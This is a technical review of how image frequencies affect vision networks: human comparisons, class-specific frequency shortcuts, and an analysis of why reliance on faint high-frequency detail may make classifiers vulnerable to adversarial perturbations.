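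High-pass filtering removes an image's average brightness, which leaves about half of its values negative, so an experimenter has to bring them back into the range of a normal picture. Stretching the values amplifies the faint detail, while adding a uniform grey leaves its contrast unchanged. Two studies that use the same cutoff can therefore show networks the same detail at very different contrast. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) added grey. They shifted each filtered image to the average grey of the whole test set and clipped any value outside the valid range, which affected fewer than 0.001% of pixels.

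### People and networks on the same filtered images

Geirhos and colleagues found that people beat networks on high-pass pictures, the opposite of what we would expect if people perceived only the low frequencies and networks perceived everything. Six observers sorted grey photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain. VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, did the same task.

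Gaussian blurring produced the low-pass images, and subtracting a blurred copy from the original produced the high-pass images. In a 224-pixel picture, a blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels halves the strength of waves at about 42/σ cycles per image. The strongest high-pass filter, with σ = 0.4, therefore halves waves at about 105 cycles per image and weakens lower frequencies more. People were more accurate than the networks on both low-pass and high-pass images, by a larger margin than on pictures with reduced contrast. As the pictures got harder, the networks increasingly gave the same few answers, while people kept spreading theirs over all 16 categories.

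This bears on the assumption that people cannot see high-frequency detail. The monitor could show patterns up to about 43 cycles per degree, just below the average limit of 47 that Ashraf and colleagues measured, so the detail was not too fine for the observers to see. Even when the detail was left faint rather than rescaled, the observers recognised objects from it better than the networks did.

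Training on the filtered images reversed the result. Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each type of distortion, and each network beat the human observers by a large margin on the type it was trained on. The filtered images therefore contained information that people did not extract in 200 milliseconds and that an ordinarily trained network could not use. The comparison is uneven, because the observers had only about ten minutes of practice while the networks trained for 100 passes through the data.

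Two earlier experiments by Dodge and Karam found a smaller benefit from such training. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), 15 people classified blurred and noisy pictures. Their accuracy fell faster with blur than with noise, while the networks' accuracy fell faster with noise. Fine-tuning the networks on the distorted images helped but left them well behind people. In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), fine-tuned networks came close to people at all but the most severe levels of distortion. The smaller benefit may be because Dodge and Karam fine-tuned networks already trained on clean images, whereas Geirhos and colleagues trained theirs from scratch on 16 categories.

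Newer networks have caught up with people on average. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 models against 90 observers on 17 sets of altered images, and the best models matched or beat people on most sets. Large training sets made the most difference. Three networks trained by SimCLR, a method that learns without labels, did remarkably well on high-pass pictures. Networks trained with labels did just as well when they received the same random crops, colour changes and blurring during training, so the gain came from those alterations, not from the absence of labels. Models and people still made their mistakes on different images.

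### Blurring the input of a larger model

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, used the same 17 image sets to ask what happens when a current type of encoder loses its fine detail at test time. They put a blur in front of OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large Transformer trained to match pictures with captions, and left the model itself unchanged. Besides accuracy they report shape bias, measured on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. It is the share of answers that follow the shape, among answers that follow either. They also report error consistency, which measures whether a model and a person get the same images right and wrong more often than chance would produce:

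$$\kappa=\frac{p_{obs}-p_{exp}}{1-p_{exp}}$$

Here p_obs is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and p_exp is the share expected from their accuracies alone. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of images by chance, and κ corrects for that agreement.

| | Accuracy | Shape bias | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
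| People (average) | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 and enlarged again | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred with σ = 2.5 pixels | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.37 |

The blur halves the strength of waves at about 17 cycles per image and removes most of the spectrum, yet accuracy dropped by only 6 points, whereas high-pass filters cut it drastically. Shape bias changed much more than accuracy under the blur, as the share of counted answers that followed texture fell from 40% on the original pictures to 4%. This is direct evidence that the model relied on fine detail for a large share of its answers when that detail conflicted with shape. Blurring also increased shape bias and consistency in almost every other model tested, including ordinary convolutional networks.

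This detail is fine but mostly visible, so the result supports a weaker statement than claim 2. The detail's visibility also conflicts with Wolff and colleagues' explanation of the result. They argue that the blur works because it resembles the filtering in the human eye and early visual system at short viewing times, and they show that it fits a standard curve of human contrast sensitivity for 200 milliseconds. But the blur leaves only about 15% of the strength of a wave at 28 cycles per image, the lower end of the band people relied on most in Subramanian and colleagues' experiment. Different viewing conditions in the two studies may explain some of the conflict.

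Part of the rise in error consistency may be a by-product of lower accuracy. Wolff and colleagues show that a model's error consistency with people is highest when its accuracy is close to theirs, and the blur lowered this model's accuracy to exactly the human average.

### Traces of compression and cameras

None of these tests settles whether current encoders respond to detail that people cannot see in ordinary photographs. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) studied this without frequency filters in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*. They altered images in ways that are often imperceptible, then trained a simple linear classifier to identify the alteration from an encoder's output. They used 47 pretrained encoders.

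The encoders trained on images and captions, such as CLIP, retained the most information about how a picture was taken and processed. With some of them, the linear classifier identified which of six JPEG settings an ImageNet picture had with over 80% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. It also exceeded 80% for the amount of sharpening and of resizing. To test for traces of the camera, the researchers covered the central 95% of each photograph, so that the classifier could learn little from its content. With every encoder trained on captions, the classifier identified the correct manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time, and with some more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing.

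An encoder may hold information about an image's JPEG compression or camera without this affecting the label it gives the image. Ramos and colleagues checked this by labelling each test image according to its nearest neighbours among the training images. Accuracy fell substantially for some models when the test image had the same JPEG setting as all the wrong classes but a different one from the correct class. When the settings were assigned at random, which is closer to ordinary use, accuracy was only slightly lower than when all the images had the same setting. They found a similar effect with 730 pairs of photographs, each showing the same scene taken with a smartphone and an older digital camera. An encoder that matched the pairs almost perfectly could drop below 85% accuracy when the competing photographs came from the same type of camera as the query.

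These alterations mainly change fine detail but also affect some coarser structure, so we can't attribute the effect to a particular band of frequencies from these results. The results show that a model can respond to differences that people overlook, and that these differences affect the label mostly when they correlate with the classes. The self-supervised encoders, trained with heavy random changes to colour and geometry, were the least affected. Ramos and colleagues also trained a caption-based model with and without such random changes, and the version trained with them had less information about the alterations in its output.

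## Frequency shortcuts tied to particular classes

Accuracy over a whole test set can hide large differences between classes. A network may need most of the spectrum to recognise a wagon but only a few stripes to recognise a zebra. A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a network to recognise a class. Most of the work on these shortcuts comes from Shunxin Wang and colleagues at the University of Twente, a separate group from Haohan Wang's, which ran the CIFAR-10 experiments at r = 12.

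### Artificial images with known frequencies

In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) began with artificial images so they could control which frequencies each class contained. They divided the spectrum of a 32-pixel image evenly into four bands, from B1 (lowest) to B4 (highest), and made four datasets of four classes, each dataset singling out a different band, b.

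| Class | Bands in its images | Fixed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The three bands other than b | Yes |
| C1 | The three bands other than b | No |
| C2 | All four bands | No |
| C3 | Only b | No |

Each image combines at least eight frequencies drawn at random from the bands of its class, favoring low frequencies, which also dominate in photographs. The fixed pattern in C0 consists of eight frequencies along the diagonal of the spectrum, from (1,1) to (15,15), and the other classes contain none of these.

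They then trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and tracked each class's F1 score over the first 500 training steps. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of images labeled as a class that belong to it) and recall (the share of the class's images that get the label). In all four datasets, C3 generally scored highest in the first steps, followed by C0, even when C3 contained only the highest band. AlexNet, VGG-16 and a smaller ResNet gave similar results.

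The group concludes that a network first learns whichever frequencies best separate the classes, low or high. The experiment supports the idea that networks learn distinctive classes first, but it is weaker evidence that they can learn high frequencies first. In the dataset where C3 has only the highest band, the other three classes all draw on the three lower bands, so a network could identify C3 as the only class without low frequencies.

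The researchers also removed two of the four bands from the test images. For the datasets that single out B1 and B4, the network's accuracy on C2 images changed by only one percentage point. Since C2 contains all four bands, they infer that the network was using a shortcut. But C1 and C2 differ only in band b. If b is one of the two remaining bands, a network can identify C2 by checking for b and one other band, which is the correct rule for these images. Their definition counts any sufficient part of the spectrum as a shortcut, even if that part defines the class.

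### What "low frequencies first" refers to

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues contrast their result with regression, in which a network learns to output a number instead of a label. In a well-known regression experiment, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, 2018) trained a six-layer network on 200 evenly spaced points to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency ones had up to ten times the amplitude.

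The contrast is misleading because "frequency" means different things in the two experiments. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes image frequency, which describes how brightness changes across a picture, from response frequency, which describes how fast a network's output changes as its input changes. The paper's finding that networks learn low frequencies first concerns only response frequency. A network whose output rises steadily with the contrast of the finest stripes in an image has a very low response frequency, although its output depends entirely on the highest image frequencies.

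Networks fit low response frequencies before high ones in classification as well as regression. Xu and colleagues found this order in networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 images, including VGG-16. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) confirmed the bias in modern CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. It also found that the bias is sensitive to the low image frequencies that dominate photographs, so response frequency and image frequency are distinct but not independent.

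He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, say that researchers widely confuse the two. For image frequencies, they argue, the dataset determines the order of learning. They use a result by Pinson and colleagues, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\frac{d|\hat r_j|^2}{dt}=c\,|\hat r_j|^2\,|\hat\phi^{\alpha}_j|\,(s_\alpha-a_\alpha)$$

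Here r̂_j is the strength of a network's filter at image frequency j, and c is a constant. The pattern φ^α is one of the main patterns in the average images of the classes, and φ̂^α_j is its strength at frequency j. The number s_α measures how strongly the pattern appears in the data, and a_α measures how much of it the network has learned so far. The filter strengthens fastest at frequencies where the pattern is strong, and it stops strengthening once a_α reaches s_α.

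The class averages of photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, so He and colleagues expect networks to learn low frequencies first in most cases, as they did in Haohan Wang's CIFAR-10 experiment. By the same reasoning, networks would learn high frequencies first on a dataset whose class averages consisted mostly of high frequencies.

### Computing a dominant frequency map

For photographs, the Twente group used ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They compared the average spectra of the classes and found that zebra pictures had more energy than the others at middle and high frequencies. Early in training, a ResNet-18 tested on low-pass and high-pass copies of the images generally had higher precision for zebras than for other classes. They caution that the spectra alone can't predict which class a network will learn first.

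To find the frequencies that a trained network needs for a class c, they removed one frequency at a time from all three colour channels of that class's images and measured the rise in the loss:

$$\text{score}_c(u,v)=\ell_c(\text{images without }(u,v))-\ell_c(\text{whole images})$$

They ranked the frequencies by this score and kept the top 5% as the class's dominant frequency map, a mask that lets those frequencies through and blocks the rest. They then filtered the test images of all ten classes with that one map and recorded two rates. The true positive rate is the share of the class's own images that the network still labels correctly. The false positive rate is the share of other classes' images that the network now assigns to this class.

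A high true positive rate alone doesn't show much, because a network that gave the same answer to every filtered image would score 100% on that class. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues regard a class as affected by a shortcut when its true positive and false positive rates are both high. In their view, the false positives show that the frequencies make the network more likely to predict the class, whatever the picture contains.

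A map that keeps 5% of the frequencies can hold a lot of information. For a 224-pixel image, that is about 2,500 coefficients per channel, as many as a low-pass filter with a radius of 28 keeps. Yin and colleagues' low-pass ImageNet network did well with even fewer, although it had trained on images filtered that way.

The table gives both rates for three classes, with the true positive rate first. Each network has its own maps. AutoAugment and AugMix randomly alter the training images. SIN adds copies of the images in the style of paintings, which keep the original shapes but not the original texture.

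| Network | Zebra | Container ship | Siamese cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.80 / 0.118 | 0.54 / 0.189 | 0.80 / 0.036 |
| ResNet-18 + AutoAugment | 0.26 / 0.009 | 0.18 / 0.062 | 0.22 / 0.007 |
| ResNet-18 + AugMix | 0.16 / 0.007 | 0.88 / 0.244 | 0.34 / 0.027 |
| ResNet-18 + SIN | 0.06 / 0.002 | 0.06 / 0.062 | 0.98 / 0.547 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.16 / 0.049 | 0.70 / 0.229 | 0.42 / 0.040 |
| VGG-16 | 0.06 / 0.053 | 0.70 / 0.420 | 0.66 / 0.044 |

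On whole images, the plain ResNet-18 recognised 96% of the zebras, 94% of the container ships and 80% of the wagons. On images with only 5% of the frequencies, it recognised 80% of the zebras, 54% of the container ships and none of the wagons. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues identify zebra and container ship as the classes with shortcuts in this network.

The rates are consistent with 50 test images per class. Assuming that number, the network labelled 40 zebras and 53 other images "zebra", so 43% of its zebra labels were right, compared with 10% if it had ignored the content of the images. For container ships the figure is 24%. The SIN-trained network labelled 49 of 50 Siamese cats correctly, but it also gave that label to 246 of the 450 other images. Only 17% of its Siamese cat labels were right, which is not much better than if it had labelled every image "Siamese cat". Geirhos and colleagues'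 ordinarily trained networks also defaulted to a few labels when the filtered images got harder. A high false positive rate can therefore mean either that the network ties a cue to the class or that it defaults to that class when the input is unfamiliar.

The result also depends on how many frequencies the map keeps. When it kept 10% instead of 5%, the SIN-trained network's false positive rate for Siamese cats fell from 0.547 to 0.104, while its true positive rate fell only from 0.98 to 0.88. When it kept 1%, the AugMix network had a true positive rate of 0.94 and a false positive rate of 0.64 for container ships.

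Neither data augmentation nor a larger network reliably removed the shortcuts. AutoAugment lowered both rates in all three classes. AugMix removed the zebra shortcut but strengthened the one for container ships. ResNet-50 lost most of the zebra shortcut and gained one for airliners (0.54 and 0.220). He and colleagues overstate the findings when they report that this study shows augmentation makes networks learn more shortcuts, since AutoAugment had the opposite effect.

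To test whether shortcuts carry over to another type of network, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues trained ViT-B, a Transformer, on ImageNet-10 and tested it on images filtered with the SIN-trained ResNet-18's maps. It scored 0.82 and 0.220 for Siamese cats, and 0.92 and 0.247 for container ships. They conclude that ViT-B can exploit the shortcuts that the ResNet-18 learned. The Siamese cat result fits this conclusion, but the container ship result does not, because the ResNet-18 itself recognised only 6% of the ships through that map and so had no shortcut for them. A simpler explanation is that ViT-B is better at recognising ships in heavily filtered images.

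### A test on horses

To test what happens to shortcuts when the images change, the group then built an out-of-distribution test called ImageNet-SCT. It has ten classes related to those of ImageNet-10, with 70 images in each. The images come in seven styles, including cartoons, paintings, sketches and toys. Horses stand in for zebras, so the correct answer for a picture of a horse is "zebra". Similarly, tabby cats stand in for Siamese cats and fishing vessels for container ships.

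The plain ResNet-18 had an average true positive rate of 0.367 over the ten classes, but only 0.029 for horses (2 out of 70). Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues attribute this to the zebra shortcut, arguing that the network learned to recognise stripes and so failed on an animal of the same shape without them. In the few pictures they give as support, the network confidently labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra, and blending that picture with one of a horse made it more confident in that label.

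The experiment shows that the network needs stripes to recognize a zebra, which is reasonable because stripes distinguish zebras from horses. It gives little support to the link with frequency shortcuts, because all six networks did badly on horses, with rates of correct labels from 0 to 0.057, whether or not the zebra map had revealed a shortcut. The AutoAugment and SIN networks, which had weak or no zebra shortcuts, labeled no horses correctly.

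Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues also argue that shortcuts can make a network seem to generalise well when the new images contain the same cue. Fishing vessels fit this, as five of the six networks scored above their own average on them. The group says the same of tabby cats, but in their table only the SIN-trained network scored above its average, by less than half a percentage point (0.491 against 0.487). The plain ResNet-18 did best on fire trucks (0.614), whose counterpart in ImageNet-10 had no shortcut.

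### Searching all of ImageNet

Scoring frequencies one at a time for each class takes too long on a large dataset. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) estimate that the 2023 method would need 8,500 hours for one ResNet-18 on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They extrapolated this figure from the ten-class dataset, assuming that time grows in proportion to the number of classes. The hierarchical search they used instead takes 220 hours on the same type of processor.

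The search narrows down the spectrum in six stages, from coarse to fine:

1. Divide the spectrum into square patches. The first are 56 by 56 coefficients, so a 224-pixel image has 16 of them.
2. Draw several hundred random masks, each of which keeps 60% of the patches.
3. Filter a sample of training images with each mask, and record the network's loss for every class.
4. Keep the masks with the lowest loss for each class.
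5. Repeat with smaller patches, and draw each new mask from inside one of the best masks of the previous stage.

Each stage keeps 60% of what remained, so six stages leave 0.6⁶, or about 5%, of the spectrum. The last two columns of the table give how many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes the network still recognised in more than half of their images when using the class's best mask. CCT is a compact Transformer with convolutional layers.

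| Stage | Patch width | Masks tried | Spectrum kept | ResNet-18 classes | CCT classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 500 | 22% | 642 | 890 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,000 | 13% | 381 | 755 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,000 | 8% | 111 | 442 |
| 6 | 2 | 2,000 | 5% | 22 | 142 |

The researchers note that images filtered at the third stage look almost the same as the originals, so the count at that stage is weak evidence about shortcuts. With 5% of the spectrum, ResNet-18 has a shortcut of this strength for 2% of the classes, ResNet-50 for 3%, the Transformer ViT-b for 5% and CCT for 14%. Lowering the threshold from half to 10% raises the counts to between 343 and 781 classes.

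The 2023 score measures how much removing one frequency affects a network when all the others are present. If two frequencies carry the same information, removing either one changes little, and the method may overlook both. The newer hierarchical search tests whether a set of frequencies is sufficient by itself, which is closer to the definition of a shortcut. On ImageNet-10, it found masks that let ResNet-18 recognise at least 60% of the images in each of six classes, including airliners, oxen and frogs. The older maps did so for only two classes, zebra and Siamese cat.

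Part of this advantage may come from a looser criterion, because the 2025 study defines shortcuts by the true positive rate alone. The search picks the mask that gives the lowest loss on a class's own images, with no penalty if it also makes other images look like that class. The results on ImageNet-SCT suggest that this happens. ResNet-18 recognised 27% of the tabby cats in whole images, but 89% after the mask removed about 95% of the spectrum. The share rose from 40% to 87% for tree frogs, and from 3% to 24% for horses, which have no stripes. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio take the high rates as a sign that the shortcuts are present in the new images, but another possible explanation is that the masks push almost any picture towards the class. In the 2023 study, which reported false positives as well, the SIN-trained network labelled 93% of the filtered tabby cats correctly and gave the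 same label to 74% of everything else.

The strongest shortcut on full ImageNet raises the same doubt. Only one class, "window screen", passed the 90% threshold for ResNet-18. The network recognised 66% of window screens in whole images and 94% in filtered ones. The researchers found similar results for ResNet-50 and ViT-b, and think these networks rely so heavily on the dominant frequencies that they fail to learn anything more meaningful about the class. But a window screen is a fine mesh, and a mask made of scattered patches can leave stripes in a picture. The filter may make many images look like window screens, and the false positive rate would show whether it does.

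Five repeated searches on CIFAR-10 produced different frequency maps for the same class, although the filtered pictures showed similar strip-like patterns. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio conclude that a shortcut corresponds to a visual pattern that different sets of frequencies can produce. On ImageNet, three runs agreed well on weak shortcuts but less well on strong ones.

### Sketches, renditions and corruptions

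To find out whether shortcuts help or harm on new images, the same researchers compared the networks' average accuracy on whole images for classes with a shortcut and classes without one.

| Test set | Contents | Classes with shortcuts, compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | New photographs, collected in the same way as the originals | Better |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet photographs with noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions | Better |
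| ImageNet-Sketch | Hand-drawn sketches | About the same |
| ImageNet-R | Cartoons, paintings, toys and other renditions of 200 classes | Worse |

The shortcut classes also did better under FGSM attacks. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio explain the pattern by noting that most shortcuts correspond to textures, which survive corruptions fairly well but disappear or change in drawings. They conclude that a benchmark full of photographs can make a network that relies on shortcuts appear to generalize better than it does.

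The better results on photographs may not come from the shortcuts. Networks can probably still recognise easy classes more often after filtering, so the search tends to select them. This can't explain why the shortcut classes did worse than the others on renditions, since they did better on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. But a class that people recognise mainly by texture may be hard to draw recognisably. Without human accuracy for each class, we can't tell how much of the drop on renditions is due to the networks.

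A network that relies on a few frequencies can still learn others. CCT had the most shortcut classes of the four networks, yet it was more accurate than ResNet-50 on corrupted images (57.7% against 48.9%) and about as accurate on ordinary ImageNet images (80.6% against 80.1%). CCT also recognised its strongest shortcut classes better in whole images than in filtered ones, so it was using more than the dominant frequencies. The two networks have different architectures, and the shortcuts are only one of several possible reasons for the gap on corrupted images.

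### Training on another class's frequencies

A more direct test of whether shortcuts do harm is to make them useless during training and see whether the network improves. Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023) did this on CIFAR-10 in *DFM-X*. They filtered some of the training images with the dominant frequency map of a different class, so a truck image might keep only the frequencies important for recognizing a bird. After this filtering, no small set of frequencies is tied to only one class.

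They tested the networks on CIFAR-C, which contains CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption. Filtering half of the training images raised ResNet-18's average accuracy on the corrupted images from 77.5% to 81.4%, while its accuracy on clean images stayed at 92.1%. AugMix alone reached 83.5% on the corrupted images, and the two methods together reached 84.6%. For ResNet-34, adding the filtered images to AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted images from 83.7% to 86.4%.

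These gains are at most weak evidence that shortcuts harm generalisation, because filtered images also make the training set more varied, which tends to help with corrupted images anyway. A better control would use random masks of the same size, which tie no frequency to any class.

He and colleagues find the frequencies a network relies on too much by following its gradient during training, rather than by using fixed maps, and then disturb or delete them. One of their two modules changes the strength of low frequencies, because they expect shortcuts in natural images to lie there.

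### Shortcuts that people can see

Frequency shortcuts overlap only partly with the high-frequency detail that people cannot see. Neither method for finding them depends on whether people can see the frequencies or where they lie in the spectrum. People can easily see textures such as the zebra's stripes and the mesh of a window screen. For Siamese cats, the networks used mostly low frequencies, and Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues describe the shortcut of the SIN-trained network as based on shape. Container ships have unusual energy at the frequencies that form horizontal and vertical lines. A map may also include some very faint detail, but a high true positive rate does not show that the network used that detail.

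Some shortcuts consist only of the very lowest frequencies. Şirin and colleagues, who define shortcuts differently from the Twente group, say a network has a low-frequency shortcut when its accuracy depends mainly on a few of the lowest frequencies and improves when these are removed from the training and test images. They measured this dependence by removing one diagonal of frequencies at a time from the test images of a trained ResNet-50. Removing the lowest diagonal, the average colour, lowered accuracy by 28% on photographs of ground surfaces and by 24% on tissue samples. Shrinking the images from 224 to 56 pixels increased these losses to 47% and 35%. On CIFAR-10, the dependence was spread more evenly across frequencies.

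This dependence makes a network vulnerable to changes in lighting or background. Fog, which mainly alters low frequencies, lowered accuracy on the texture datasets by up to 70%, while a mild blur had little effect. When Şirin and colleagues removed the low frequencies before training and testing, accuracy in fog improved by up to 40%. However, the new networks rely more on higher frequencies and can be more sensitive to damage to them. Their accuracy on blurred images sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

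They found a similar effect in NICO++, a dataset of everyday photographs showing 60 object categories, such as rabbits and flowers, in six kinds of surroundings, including grass, rock and water. They trained a ResNet-50 on four kinds of surroundings and tested it on a fifth. Removing the lowest frequencies raised its accuracy by 8% in one such split and 4% in another, and they saw the same behaviour in seven others. They think the networks had learned the typical background of a category along with the object.

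On galaxy and satellite images, the networks also depended mainly on low frequencies. Şirin and colleagues do not call this a shortcut, because removing the low frequencies lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by about 1%. But the networks trained without them did 3% to 7% better on corrupted images.

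## The theoretical argument from high-frequency reliance to adversarial vulnerability

The filtering experiments do not settle claim 3, that adversarial perturbations work through a classifier's use of fine detail. The best-known argument for this claim is a short formal statement by Wang and colleagues, who split CIFAR-10 images at r = 12.

### Remark 1 and Corollary 1

They start from two assumptions:

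- A1: People perceive only x_l, while a CNN perceives both x_l and x_h.
- A2: For the classifier f_θ, there is at least one image whose predicted label changes when the high frequencies go, so that f_θ(x) ≠ f_θ(x_l).

Remark 1 uses only A1. People label the training images, so under A1 the label y depends on x_l alone. The network receives the whole image, and the training loss doesn't distinguish x_l from x_h, so the network may learn to use x_h wherever that lowers the loss. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from overfitting, because x_h can contain regularities that also hold in new images.

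Corollary 1 adds A2. A classifier is accurate on an image if f_θ(x) = y, and robust on it if f_θ(x′) = y for every altered image x′ within a distance ε of x. According to the corollary, there is an image on which the classifier cannot be both accurate and robust, as long as ε > d(x, x_l), where d is any measure of distance. Wang and colleagues omit the proof, which is short:

1. Suppose the classifier is accurate on the image from A2, so f_θ(x) = y.
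2. By A2, f_θ(x_l) differs from f_θ(x), so f_θ(x_l) ≠ y.
3. Since d(x, x_l) < ε, an attacker may replace x with x_l, so the classifier is not robust on x.

These steps don't use A1. It justifies counting the classifier's answer on x_l as a mistake, since a person would still give x_l the label y. If the filter blurs a picture so much that people can't recognise it either, a changed answer is not evidence of a flaw in the classifier.

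The proof doesn't depend on frequency and would also work with a slightly rotated or recoloured copy in place of x_l. Only A2 is specific to high frequencies, and whether it holds is an empirical question. A2 concerns a single image, so the eight CIFAR-10 examples satisfy it, however common or rare such images are.

### How far low-pass filtering moves an image

The corollary applies only to budgets larger than d(x, x_l), which is usually large. Suppose that the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image have a standard deviation of a fifth of the full range, and that power falls off as 1/f². Removing all frequencies beyond r = 12 then changes the pixels by about 18/255 (root mean square), or about 13/255 with the steeper slope of 2.4. The largest change to any one pixel is at least as big as the root-mean-square change and usually several times bigger. An attacker with the usual budget of 8/255 therefore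 cannot change a typical image x into x_l.

A filter with a larger cutoff radius alters the pixels less, but it also changes fewer of the classifier's answers. In *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested MobileNetV1, a small convolutional network, on low-pass ImageNet photographs. It scored 72.8% at r = 105, compared with 73.2% on unfiltered images. By the same rough estimate, that filter changes the pixels by 5/255 to 9/255, still more than the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

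Even if the perturbation budget is large enough to allow the filter's changes, the corollary explains adversarial examples only for images that the network mislabels after filtering. Those were about a fifth of the images in Jo and Bengio's experiment, but PGD fooled Wang and colleagues' ResNet-18 on nearly every image, so the corollary does not explain most successful attacks.

The corollary also does not imply its converse, so a classifier that ignores high frequencies may still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues retrained MobileNetV1 on ImageNet photographs containing only frequencies up to 25 cycles per image. It correctly classified 66.5% of new photographs filtered in the same way, but only 0.2% after a PGD attack confined to those frequencies.

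### A classifier with two inputs

An attacker only has to alter the few patterns in x_h that the classifier weighs most heavily, which may take a much smaller change than removing all of x_h. A made-up classifier with two input numbers, a and b, shows when this works.

The label y is +1 or −1. The number a equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. The number b is always 0.02y, so it is tiny but always has the same sign as y. The rule sign(a + 100b) is 100% accurate because 100b equals 2y, which is large enough to give the sum the correct sign even when a is wrong.

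An attacker who can shift each number by up to 0.03 can move b from 0.02y to −0.01y, which turns the term 100b from 2y into −y. If a was right, the two terms cancel, and a small shift in a tips the sum to the wrong side. If a was wrong, both terms point the wrong way. The rule therefore fails every time. The rule sign(a) ignores b and scores 90% with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.03 can't change the sign of a.

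If b is 0.5y instead, the rule sign(a + 4b) still adds 2y to a and is 100% accurate. The attacker can change the sum by at most 0.03 + 4 × 0.03 = 0.15. The sum is always at least 1 away from zero, so the rule stays 100% accurate under attack.

| Size of b | Rule | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with shifts up to 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | sign(a + 100b) | 100% | 0% |
| 0.02 | sign(a) | 90% | 90% |
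| 0.5 | sign(a + 4b) | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | sign(a) | 90% | 90% |

For any rule that takes the sign of a weighted sum, an attacker with budget ε can reduce the margin by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The rule survives on an input if

$$y\sum_i w_i x_i>\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

A cue of size m that always agrees with the label adds wm to the classifier's margin, where w is the cue's weight. An attacker who can change the cue by up to ε can remove wε, so the cue helps under attack only if m is larger than ε. This condition does not depend on frequency, so it applies to an image's average colour as well as its fine detail. A classifier that relied on a colour difference of 2/255 between classes would be fragile, even though average colour is the lowest-frequency part of an image.

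The example also shows a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which Wang and colleagues wanted their corollary to establish. When b is 0.02y, the best rule is 100% accurate without an attack, but no rule can exceed 90% against this attacker, who can always set b to zero and leave only a. This trade-off comes from the data, so a better training method would not remove it.

### Faint detail and visible texture

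Most high-frequency detail in a photograph is faint, like b. On the estimate above, with power falling as 1/f², a single wave in a CIFAR-10 image has an amplitude of about 11/255 at 2 cycles per image and 1.4/255 at 16. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can erase at least five of the 16-cycle waves at once, whatever their phases. The whole high-frequency component is too strong to erase, but a classifier that gives a large weight to a few of its waves is vulnerable. It needs large weights to use such faint signals, just as the rule for b needed a weight of 100.

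Visible texture resembles the larger b. According to *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, high-frequency bands typically capture texture and sharp transitions. Some of these are very strong. A zebra's stripes vary by perhaps 100/255 either side of the middle of the brightness range, so a change of 8/255 hardly weakens them. A classifier could rely on stripes and still resist such an attack, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, since it may also attach large weights to faint patterns that happen to occur with the stripes.

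By this estimate, every individual wave in a CIFAR-10 image from about 3 cycles per image upwards is weaker than 8/255, so an attacker has many weak patterns to use at low frequencies too. This is a problem for any explanation based on high frequencies alone, and it fits Yin and colleagues' finding that their network was fragile at almost every frequency. Much newer models that combine images with text are also vulnerable at both low and high frequencies. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), PGD at 8/255 succeeded on 79% of 400 samples when restricted to low frequencies and on 82% when restricted to high ones.

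### Small filters as a cause of high-frequency perturbations

The argument so far takes the network's weights as given. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, tried to explain why convolutional networks would give weight to high frequencies. The peer-reviewed version is Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*.

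The argument starts from implicit bias. Many different settings of a large network's weights fit the training data equally well, and the network's design influences which one training reaches. Earlier theory by Gunasekar and colleagues covers linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps between layers, so their L layers are equivalent to one set of weights β. When the filters are as wide as the image, training favours a β whose Fourier transform has a small ℓ_{2/L} norm, so β concentrates on a few frequencies. The theory does not determine whether these frequencies are high or low.

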